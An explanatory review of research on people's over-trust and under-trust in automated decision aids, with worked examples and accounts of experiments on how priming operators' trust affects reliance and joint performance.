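# Over-trust in automated decision aids, and what priming operators' trust does to joint performance

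## What it means to trust an automated aid too much or too little

An automated decision aid proposes a decision that a person may accept, change or reject. Examples include a cockpit system that tells a pilot to climb, a program that marks suspicious X-rays and a chatbot that answers a doctor's question. An automated scheduler is a decision aid that assigns tasks to vehicles, people or machines and puts the tasks in order. The person supervising the automation, called the operator, sets goals, watches the automation do the moment-to-moment work and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control.

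Supervision of this kind can fail because operators trust the automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions later researchers have largely kept, gives examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed an Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefit of having them.

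In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these failures misuse and disuse, terms that are still in use. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead operators to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of healthy cases, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. It is reasonable for an operator to learn to ignore such an alarm, but that operator will still miss the real fault. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effect on human performance.

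Misuse and disuse are behaviours, while trust is an attitude, what operators think and feel about whether the aid will help them reach a goal in an uncertain situation where they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the aid's output or leaving it to act. Over-trust is more trust than the aid's capability warrants, and under-trust is less. (Lee and See call under-trust "distrust", though an operator can trust an aid a good deal and still less than it deserves.) Automation bias means accepting an aid's output without seeking or heeding contrary information. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies the term to users who defer to a system despite available contradictory evidence.

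Calibration is the match between trust and what the aid can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust is well calibrated on the diagonal, excessive above it and deficient below. They use "resolution" to mean how finely trust separates good automation from bad. If an aid's accuracy ranges from 50 to 95 per cent but the operator's trust rating moves only from 6 to 7 on a ten-point scale, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator might rightly trust a scheduler to find short routes but not to judge which target matters most, or trust it in clear weather but not in fog.

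### What each error costs

Suppose an aid gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases and a person working alone gives it in 70. Each case has two possible answers, and the errors are independent, meaning the person is equally likely to err whether or not the aid does. Both are then right in 56 cases (0.8 × 0.7 × 100), only the aid in 24, only the person in 14, and neither in 6.

| | Cases | Right if the person always accepts | Right if the person never accepts | Right if the person always chooses correctly |
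|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the aid right | 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 70 | 94 |

With complete over-trust, the person loses the 14 cases where they had the right answer and gave it up. With complete under-trust, they lose 24. Which loss is larger depends on the person's skill as well as the aid's. If the aid were right in only 60 cases, the same person would lose 28 by always accepting its answers and 18 by never accepting them. This fits one cause of misuse and disuse given in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), that operators misjudge the value of the automated or the manual alternative. Another is that they do not recognise that they have a choice.

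The aid and the person disagree in 38 cases. If the person resolves a share *q* of these correctly, the joint result is 56 + 38*q*. Tossing a coin gives 75, which is worse than the 80 from blind acceptance. To beat 80, the person must choose correctly in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63 per cent. Choosing correctly in three quarters of them gives 84.5. No real operator reaches the ceiling of 94, because that requires knowing which answer is wrong in every disagreement. The ceiling also depends on the aid's and the person's errors being independent. If the person also gets all 20 of the aid's wrong cases wrong, the ceiling drops to 80 and the person cannot improve on the aid.

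An operator who knows both accuracy figures exactly, and nothing else, should always accept the aid's advice and will score 80. Scoring higher, up to 94, requires telling cases apart, which depends on resolution and specificity. A briefing that only raises or lowers trust in general can stop an operator from rejecting a good aid outright, or prompt more checking of a poor one, but it gives no information about which advice is bad.

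### Why reliance can part from trust

Lee and See describe trust as part of a sequence, taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Self-confidence, workload and perceived risk also affect what the operator intends, and a shortage of time affects whether he carries it out. Overload can therefore increase or reduce reliance. An overloaded operator may rely on an aid he distrusts if accepting a recommendation takes one click and checking it takes a minute, but he may lack the time to use an aid he trusts if he must set it up first.

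Participants in a US Air Force thesis study relied on an aid they had come to distrust. In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, Daly (2002) gave 40 participants, in four groups of ten, a simulated command-and-control task in which a system recommended actions. For two groups, the scenario contained signs that an adversary was tampering with the information. Daly also varied the workload. The groups that saw no signs of tampering ended with average trust of 4.72 and 4.90 on a six-point scale and accepted 82 and 84 per cent of recommendations. The groups that saw the signs ended with lower but similar trust, 3.54 and 3.38. The one with the lighter workload accepted 42 per cent of recommendations, while the one with the heavier workload accepted 62 per cent.

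Across all participants in Daly's data, trust still correlated strongly with acceptance, at 0.68. But he collected the trust ratings after the session, so participants could have based them partly on how much they had just used the system. The gap between 42 and 62 per cent was only narrowly statistically significant, as one would expect with groups of ten.

In a US Army experiment, neither aviators' general propensity to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used automation. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports the experiment, in which 17 military aviators did four tasks at once in trials of about five minutes. They could hand any task to automation, and the system prompted them to do so when their performance dipped. Higher workload did predict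 more compliance with these prompts. The aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable.

Failing to find a link in a sample of only 17 people is weak evidence that none exists, and Daly had produced a far larger spread in trust by giving half his participants a reason to be suspicious. The two experiments are compatible if large differences in trust change behaviour but the demands of the task mask the effect of small ones. Both found that operators rely more on the automation when they are busier.

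### How researchers measure trust

Most researchers measure trust by asking people to report it. The most popular questionnaire is the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), an Air Force report, laid the groundwork for it. Respondents rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system" from 1 to 7, usually after a trial.

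The scale has known faults. An expert review in *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of human–robot interaction questionnaires, points out that the developers tested single words, while the finished scale consists of sentences. They did not report how they turned the words into sentences, and it is unclear whether they tested the sentences. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the original version skews answers towards positive ratings. A researcher who reads an average of 5 out of 7 as over-trust may therefore be seeing the questionnaire's bias. This bias affects comparisons between groups less if they filled in the same form. Even without it, no score on the scale could establish over-trust by itself, since 5 out of 7 has no fixed equivalent in percentage accuracy. A questionnaire completed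 at the end also obscures any rise and fall in trust during the trial.

To see such changes, experimenters ask for a single rating every few minutes while the work goes on. This interrupts the task, and one number cannot show which function of the aid the operator has stopped trusting. It does expose trust inertia, the delay with which trust follows the performance the operator sees. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the delay. In its simplest form, with *T* for present trust, *C* for the trust that observed performance warrants and τ for a time constant, it reads:

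d*T*/d*t* = (*C* − *T*)/τ

The gap between *T* and *C* shrinks to 37 per cent of its initial size after one time constant, τ, and to 5 per cent after three. If τ were ten minutes, an operator who started with too much trust would still have more than a third of the excess after ten minutes, and hardly any after half an hour. Starting with the wrong level of trust would therefore do the most harm in short missions.

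Behavioural measures do not require questioning operators. Ranes and colleagues recommend several, including how often operators comply with a recommendation, hand over a task unprompted or override the automation, and how long they take to respond to it. In the worked example, a person who ignores the aid will still give the same answer as the aid in 62 of the 100 cases, the 56 where both are right and the 6 where both are wrong. An acceptance rate of 62 per cent could therefore occur without any reliance on the aid. Researchers can detect reliance only from cases where the operator's own judgement and the aid's advice disagree, and they need to know which advice was wrong to tell whether the operator relied on it too much or too little. Even then, they cannot tell from these measures why operators acted as they did. Operators may accept advice from haste, as in Daly's overloaded group,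 and Lee and See note that people sometimes knowingly sacrifice performance to learn how the automation behaves.

Experiments on schedulers commonly also measure joint performance, the result that the person and aid achieve together, and utilization, the share of mission time the operator spends on tasks. Utilization is used as a measure of workload, though it leaves out time the operator spends thinking without touching the controls.

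### Where trust comes from, and what priming can change

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust*, reviewed 127 studies and sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, situational trust varies with the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience and information about systems. For experiments on priming, it is useful to divide learned trust into initial trust, which the operator holds before working with the aid on the real task, and trust learned in use. Colleagues' reports or a bad experience with another machine can lower initial trust.

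An operator's initial trust can last beyond the first few minutes because trust and reliance reinforce each other. Lee and See describe two operators whose initial trust differs slightly. One uses the automation, sees it work and comes to trust it more, while the other keeps manual control, learns little about the automation and may trust it less. This effect is strongest when operators can observe the automation only by using it, as with a pump controller. Operators can more easily correct their trust in an aid that only gives advice, because they see its recommendations even when they reject them and can sometimes find out later whether the advice was right.

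Trust priming means giving operators information or impressions, before or during use, to raise or lower their trust. The message may concern any of the three grounds for trust that Lee and See distinguish: performance (what the automation has achieved), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The message can also be false. In a 1995 experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but hearsay that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this effect. The hearsay raised trust but made it less accurate. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, tested priming both before and during simulated missions.

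In social psychology, priming usually means exposing people to a cue whose influence they do not notice. In a typical experiment, participants handled words associated with old age, and researchers then measured how fast they walked. Several well-known results of this kind failed to replicate in other laboratories. Those failures do not apply directly to trust priming, because operators are mostly aware of the message. They read what earlier users thought of a scheduler, or hear how accurate it is, and can decide how much weight to give that information. However, participants who are aware of the message can also guess what the experimenter expects and rate the aid accordingly. Higher ratings after praise are therefore weak evidence unless reliance or joint performance also changes.

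Much of the evidence on trust comes from students and other novices working on simplified versions of real systems, which Lee and See call microworlds. They warn that operators' judgements grow out of long experience with colleagues and procedures, which a laboratory session cannot supply. Daly wanted his own test repeated with working weapons directors. Some findings do hold for professionals. People who monitor automation alongside other tasks miss many of its failures, and experienced pilots did the same when researchers repeated the experiment with them. But in one comparison pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, so a message that brings students' trust to the right level could easily fail to do so with professionals.

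## 1987 to 2003: experiments find both too much trust and too little

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, argued in the 1970s that trust affects how people deal with automation, much as it affects how they deal with one another. In 1987 Bonnie Muir of the University of Toronto turned this idea into a testable theory by combining two accounts of trust between people. According to the sociologist Bernard Barber, we expect those we trust to keep behaving in a regular way, to be competent, and to put our interests first when their position requires it. The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied couples, had described how trust grows. It rests first on predictability, the partner's consistent behavior, then on dependability, a belief about the partner's character, and finally on faith, which extends to situations the couple have not yet faced.

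An operator can form similar judgements about a pump controller. He can notice whether it behaves consistently, decide that it is sound equipment, and believe that it will handle a kind of fault that has not occurred before. Researchers could ask him to rate each of these and see which best predicted his overall trust.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated milk plant

Muir and Neville Moray tested the theory in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. They could leave a pump to its automatic controller or run it by hand, and the experimenters made the automation err. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered that trust, even an error that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function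 spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component.

Operators used automation they trusted and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. They also watched trusted automation less, which saves effort but means they take longer to discover when their trust is misplaced.

Muir had expected trust to grow from predictability to dependability to faith. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, the plan for a later replication, points out that the 1996 results suggested the opposite order, with faith first. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication. The order in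 which the bases of trust develop is therefore unsettled, but this does not bear directly on the link between trust and use, which other researchers had meanwhile found in the same kind of plant.

John Lee and Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study how trust changes from trial to trial. In 1992 they fitted a time-series model in which an operator's trust depends on his trust after the previous trial, on how well the plant performed and on the size of any fault. A simplified version shows how such a model behaves. Let *T*ₜ be trust after trial *t*, *C*ₜ the trust that the events of that trial warrant, and *a* the share of earlier trust that carries over:

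*T*ₜ = *aT*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *a*)*C*ₜ

This is the trial-by-trial counterpart of the differential equation for trust inertia. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and a fault has lowered an operator's trust from 8 to 4 on a ten-point scale. If the controller then works perfectly and warrants trust of 8, the operator's trust will be 6 after one trial, 7 after two and 7.5 after three. Lee and Moray found that trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually once the fault was gone.

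Operators deciding whether to take manual control considered how well they could run the plant themselves as well as how much they trusted the automation. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments in which he tracked operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence alongside their choices between automatic and manual control. In their 1994 paper, Lee and Moray concluded that operators generally use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own manual control, and take over when the reverse is true. A model containing trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing preference for automatic or manual control accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers.

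Two operators can therefore trust a controller equally and treat it in opposite ways. If both rate their trust at 6, an operator with a self-confidence of 8 will tend to work by hand, while one with a self-confidence of 4 will tend to leave the controller on. Raising trust from 6 to 7 would probably change neither operator's behaviour. It would matter most to someone whose self-confidence lay between 6 and 7. An operator who rejects a good controller may have judged it correctly but overestimated his own skill, in which case telling him more about the controller will not correct the mistake.

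### Failures that busy people miss

The milk plant's operators had running the plant as their main job, and they could see a fault's effects in how it behaved. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who had to supervise automation while doing other tasks. Participants without pilot training flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it on target with a joystick and managing its fuel, while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the automation failed, participants had to notice the fault and correct it themselves. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent, and alternated between those levels for others.

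After about 20 minutes, the participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. In another experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues took the results as the first experimental evidence that performance is harmed by automation-induced complacency, in which people watch automation too little because it seems to be working.

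The comparison between one task and several is strong evidence that workload matters, because participants could detect the failures when they had nothing else to do. It is weaker evidence of over-trust, because someone with three tasks has to take attention from one of them, and the gauges that a machine is already watching are a sensible choice. To show that participants trusted the automation too much, an experimenter would need to know how often they looked at the gauges and how often they should have.

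### Missed events and wrong instructions

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who had an automated aid with people doing the same work without one. They distinguished omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem that the aid has not flagged, from commission errors, in which people follow the aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary information. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research.

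Eighty undergraduates worked alone on a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the map and gauges were always right. The eight trials, each a little more than eight minutes long, included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, missed six, and gave a wrong instruction for six.

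| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The report gives no separate score for the unaided group on the six events with wrong instructions. The figure here is what remains when the other scores are subtracted from the total.)

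Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Even so, the aided group did better overall, with about 11 more correct responses when the aid was right and about 6 fewer when it failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the gap on the failed events as a cause for alarm about cockpit design. Whether it should be depends on how much harm each error does, since the aid's net benefit would disappear if errors on the events it mishandled were about 1.8 times as harmful as errors on the others.

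The aided students' average score was also very close to the 88 they would have earned by always following the aid. Students without the aid got nearly all of the other 12 events right, so people had the skill to correct the aid where it failed, but students with the aid often did not use that skill.

Asked afterwards, the students estimated on average that the aid had announced 81 per cent of events, when it had announced 94 per cent. They underestimated how often its instructions were correct by almost as much. By these estimates they trusted the aid too little, yet most of them followed at least half of its wrong instructions. Students who thought that it gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Commission errors correlated more strongly, at 0.66, with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map. As with Daly's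 trust ratings, participants may have based these answers on what they had just done.

Skitka then tried several remedies with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference to either error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or telling students during training that they must check the aid. Training that explained omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. Students who have learned to distrust instructions can check each one as it appears, but they have to watch constantly for events the aid misses, because nothing prompts them to check.

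Trained pilots made the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The link with felt accountability came from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so operators' accounts of how they checked are hard to rely on. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results fit this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since students who had learned about the errors still followed more than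 four in ten of the wrong instructions.

### A poor flight plan

Each event in Skitka's simulator had one correct response. But a planning aid, like an automated scheduler, proposes one of many possible plans, and a bad proposal may look reasonable. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested how such proposals affect the plans experts choose.

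Thirty pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, rerouted simulated flights around storms. All had maps of current and forecast weather, and the computer worked out the time and fuel for any route. Ten pilots had to draw their routes themselves, leg by leg. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The remaining ten could do both, and the computer also suggested a route at the start of each case.

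The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested a poor route for a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The route ran east between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge, while a western route was safer. The experimenters chose this case to see whether pilots would use what they knew about forecasts to reject the suggestion.

| Flight | Computer's suggestion | Drew own routes | Could ask for a route | Received a suggestion |
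|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable, close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Good, with a tailwind | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor, between two storms | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Slightly quicker, less cautious | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The figures are the number of pilots who chose the computer's route or, for the Oakland and Albuquerque flights, went around the storm on the same side as that route.

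Layton and colleagues explained the large difference on the Portland flight using what the pilots said as they worked. To draw a route leg by leg, a pilot had to zoom in on the point where he would turn south past the storm. He saw there how close the shorter route came to the storm, wondered whether the forecast might be wrong, and often chose to stay further north. Most pilots with a computer-made route looked at it on the national map, saw that it avoided the storm and accepted it. Both choices were reasonable, but drawing the route led pilots to think about a risk that the others seldom considered.

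Nine of the ten pilots who received the poor suggestion for San Antonio worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five of those who had to draw their own. Several of those given the suggestion produced the western route, saw moderate turbulence on its last third and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One pilot who did this said afterwards that the western route was better. He had looked for contrary information and found it, but had compared the two routes badly.

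For this reason, Layton and colleagues called "overreliance" too shallow a label. They recorded no trust ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether the pilots who took the eastern route trusted the computer more than the others. A message that lowered the pilots' trust in general might have made them explore more alternatives, which most were already doing, but it would not necessarily have made them apply the same test to both routes.

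The evidence that a suggestion can lead pilots to a bad plan is also weaker than the 40 per cent figure suggests. If the choice of tools had no effect, about 30 per cent of such experiments would still show a gap at least as wide as that between one pilot in ten and four in ten. The Portland result is much harder to attribute to chance, and it establishes that computer-made routes affect what pilots choose. For San Antonio, the verbal records add evidence of errors in the pilots' reasoning, which the counts cannot provide.

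Pilots who worked without suggestions also made poor choices. On the Oakland flight, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, using about 3 per cent more fuel and adding about eight minutes. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the wind map. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot went all the way round the eastern side of the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required. Another chose the poor route between the storms without any prompting, because he picked one waypoint at a time and never compared the whole journey with an alternative. Layton and colleagues suggested that a better system might show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to compare them, but warned that pilots might then overlook any route the computer had not shown.

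### Visible errors and the loss of trust

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found people trusting automation too little. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

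Such distrust can arise even when people see every result. Suppose an aid is wrong on 10 slides in 100 and a student is wrong on 20. If several of the aid's errors are on slides the student finds easy, she may conclude that it cannot help her with the hard ones. But it can still help her if they err on different slides, as in the earlier worked example.

Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why the aid might err prevented much of this loss of trust. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve the trust. An explanation can therefore correct under-trust in a good aid but also produce over-trust in a poor one. A student might learn, for instance, that the program can mistake a man-shaped shadow for a soldier. This helps her understand an odd mistake, but it does not tell her how often the program makes one. She could use the explanation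 to doubt the aid on slides with such shadows and accept its answer on others, but the general rise in trust does not show that students did this.

### Why one error appears rather than the other

By 2003 these experiments had established that people trust aids both too much and too little, sometimes when the aids are right most of the time. An aid's reliability was therefore not enough to predict which error people would make. Workload also had an influence, which Parasuraman and colleagues had shown directly by testing detection with and without competing tasks.

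The evidence on visible failures comes partly from comparing different experiments. Milk-plant operators and students searching for soldiers saw the automation fail, and both groups then trusted it less. In Skitka's simulator, students had to look away from the joystick task to discover that the aid was wrong, and if they missed a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. Her report mentions feedback on performance only for the practice trials. Students could miss several events without learning of it, so those failures gave them little reason to trust the aid less or change what they did.

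The task also determines what operators can do when they doubt the automation. In the milk plant, they could switch to manual control, and whether they did depended on their confidence in their own skill. A pilot who doubted a suggested route had to find a better one among very many possible routes. None of these experiments varied workload and the visibility of failures together, so they could not show how much each contributes or whether the same person would switch between trusting too much and trusting too little.

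In May 2003 the European air traffic management programme EATMP issued *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review meant to help designers foster trust in computer tools for air traffic control. More trust would help a controller who dismisses a reliable tool after one visible mistake, but a busy controller who no longer checks the tool would need something to alert him to its failures.

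## 2002 to 2008: researchers shift reliance by changing what people are told

When two groups use aids of different reliability, one group may sensibly rely more on its aid because that aid is more reliable. From 2002, several research teams ruled out this explanation by giving every group the same aid and varying only how they introduced it. Any difference in reliance between groups was then due to either the introduction or chance.

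### Two ways to describe a detection aid

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University, comparing reliance on automated aids with reliance on human ones in a visual detection task. In experiments of this kind, students heard either the favourable wording, that the aid "usually made about half as many errors as most participants", or the unfavourable one, that it "usually made about 10 errors in 200 trials". Clare quotes both wordings and credits them jointly to these experiments and to a 2005 study by Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan.

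Both statements can be true of the same aid, if most participants make 20 errors in 200 trials. A student who hears the first will compare the aid with people like herself and learn that it is probably better than she is. She does not learn how often it is wrong, because the statement would also fit an aid that made 40 errors where most people made 80. A student who hears the second is told how many errors the aid makes, but she has to estimate her own to make the comparison. If she makes 20 errors but believes she makes eight, she will turn down an aid that makes half as many errors as she does.

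The comparison mattered because of how the 2002 experiments measured reliance. After 200 trials, students said whether they would rely on the aid for ten trials drawn at random from those they had just done. Because the trials were random, the right answer depended only on whether the aid was more accurate than they were. Lee and Moray had found that operators weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in themselves, and the first wording is relevant to both.

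Clare describes the effect of the wording on reliance as subtle and gives no figure for it. The two sentences also contain different information, so comparing them is not a clean test of praise against criticism. A clean test would require telling one group that the aid was right in 190 of 200 trials and the other that it was wrong in ten. Stating the number of errors does not always discourage people. When the experimenters told half of the students the aid's total errors, those students rated it more favourably than the others did, whether the aid was a person or a machine.

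### A proven product or an untested prototype

In *Don't Let Me Down* (2006), Mayer, Fisk and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used fuller descriptions to give people high, low or neutral expectations of a collision-avoidance system. For each person, the system's errors were either all false alarms or all misses. People with high expectations relied on it more, both at the start and overall. Only those in the neutral group began to adjust to the type of error their system made.

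*Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) gives a longer account of what appears to be the same experiment. Students used arrow keys to keep a drifting square inside a box while the system watched for obstacles in front of a simulated tractor. They could check the system by holding down the space bar to see the field, but they could not steer the square at the same time. There were 120 events in half an hour, and the system was right about 90 per cent of the time for every group.

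| What students heard about the system | Average accuracy they expected | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Proven in the industry and highly reliable | 86% | 2.2 |
| A prototype | 59% | 30.6 |
| Highly reliable but may err, with an explanation of misses and false alarms | 77% | 33.3 |

The difference in checking is very large, but it comes from only 13 students. A simulator fault lost the data of seven others, all from the false-alarm condition, and the experimenters excluded two more who had checked far more often than the rest. One of those two had been told that the system was proven. Five students remained in that group, and if the excluded student had made 173 checks, including that student would have raised the group's average to that of the prototype group. Only three students remained in the group that heard about misses and false alarms, so if this is the 2006 experiment,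 the evidence that only the neutral group adjusted is very weak.

Mayer and colleagues called the high-expectation group's behaviour over-reliance because that group relied on the system more than the others did. We cannot tell from this comparison which group checked the right number of times.

The 2009 report includes a larger experiment, with 60 students and 60 adults aged about 70. They played a warehouse manager, matching the labels on incoming packages while an aid announced when each departing truck was full. To check whether a truck was full, they had to stop matching labels. One group read that the aid came from a company that had worked on such systems since 1975, that tests showed it set the industry standard, and that the maker expected no errors. A second group read that the aid was a first prototype from a company that had entered the field in 2000 and had not begun testing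 it. A third group, as before, was told that the aid was very reliable and what its errors might look like. The aid was in fact 90 per cent reliable for the first hour.

In the first 20 minutes, students who had read that the aid was a proven product relied on it 58 per cent of the time, compared with 40.5 per cent for those who had read that it was a prototype and 35 per cent for those who had learned about errors. Among older adults, reliance differed by less than 5 percentage points between the proven-product and prototype groups, but those who had learned about errors relied on the aid 21 points less than the proven-product group.

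In both age groups, people relied least on the aid after an explanation of its possible errors, even though their expectations of its performance were about the same as the "proven" group's. A researcher who had measured only their expectations would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Mayer and colleagues suggest that these people recognised errors more easily, remembered them and so underestimated the aid. They also point out that many automation experiments begin with this kind of explanation, which may lower reliance before the experiment itself starts.

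Lower reliance may have been reasonable here. A full truck earned 100 points, while a truck sent too early or overloaded lost 200, so each error meant a 300-point difference. For someone whose aid gave a false alarm with one truck in ten, looking at the truck after every alert would have saved an average of 30 points per truck. Students could also earn 30 points by matching three packages, but that normally takes longer than a glance at the truck. Some of the people who checked often may therefore have been better calibrated than those who trusted the praise. The report analyses how often people checked but not how well they did at the two tasks, so it doesn't show the effect on joint performance.

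### How long an introduction lasts

Mayer and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the introductions after the first 20 minutes and concluded that such effects are short-lived. In the first block of trucks, students who had read about the proven product followed alerts about 16 points more often than those who had read about the prototype. The gap was still 15.5 points in the second block and 10.5 in the third. With 20 students in each group and wide differences between individuals, the standard error of such a gap is about 10 points, so the experiment could not distinguish a lasting effect of 15 points from none. Even an effect that lasted only 20 minutes would cover a whole short mission.

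By the end, people's experience with the aid affected their reliance on it much more than what they had read. In a fourth block, the experimenters cut the aid's reliability to 60 per cent without telling anyone. Students whose aid gave false alarms followed 34 per cent of its alerts, while those whose alerts were always correct followed 79 per cent. When the aid was silent, people whose aid overlooked full trucks did not check significantly more than people whose aid never overlooked any. Skitka's training had likewise helped students handle wrong instructions but not missed events.

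A description can also raise expectations that an aid then fails to meet. In an experiment that Madhavan and Wiegmann published in 2007, people searched X-ray images of luggage for hidden weapons with an aid labelled either "expert" or "novice". The label had no effect when the aid was 90 per cent reliable. When it was 70 per cent reliable, people at first relied more on the "expert", then cut back after seeing its errors. Wickens, Helleberg and Xu had found in 2002 that pilots who knew in advance that a system was imperfect reduced their reliance less when it made a mistake. A designer who praises an aid highly may therefore gain some early reliance but lose it once the aid fails, and the size of the loss will depend on how many failures users notice.

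Mayer and colleagues found an effect at 90 per cent reliability, where Madhavan and Wiegmann had found none. They attribute the difference to workload. In their account, luggage screeners with nothing else to do could see for themselves how good the aid was, while people busy with packages had to rely on what they had read. This is plausible, and if it is right, priming should affect busy operators most. But the two experiments also used different tasks and descriptions, and neither team varied the workload to test the explanation.

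### Wrong figures for reliability

Descriptions such as "prototype" and "industry standard" don't correspond to a specific percentage, so it is hard to say how far they mislead. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) instead introduced automation as 90, 75 or 60 per cent reliable when the true figure was 75, and followed people's expectations, perceptions and use over time. This design allows researchers to compare the effects of overstating and understating reliability with those of an accurate introduction, which the Georgia Tech team's earlier experiments could not do.

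People should take longer to discover that an aid is better than its description than to discover that it is worse. Suppose an aid is right 75 per cent of the time, and its user sees whether each piece of advice was right and starts out thinking the stated and true figures equally likely. If the user was told 90 per cent, the evidence will on average favour the true figure by 20 to 1 after about 32 pieces of advice. If the user was told 60 per cent, reaching the same odds takes about 60 pieces. An error is rare for a 90 per cent aid, so each one is strong evidence against the claim, while each success is only slightly more likely at 75 per cent than at 60.

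That is the speed of an ideal observer with full feedback. Real users will usually take longer because they have other duties and may see little of what an aid does once they ignore it or stop checking it.

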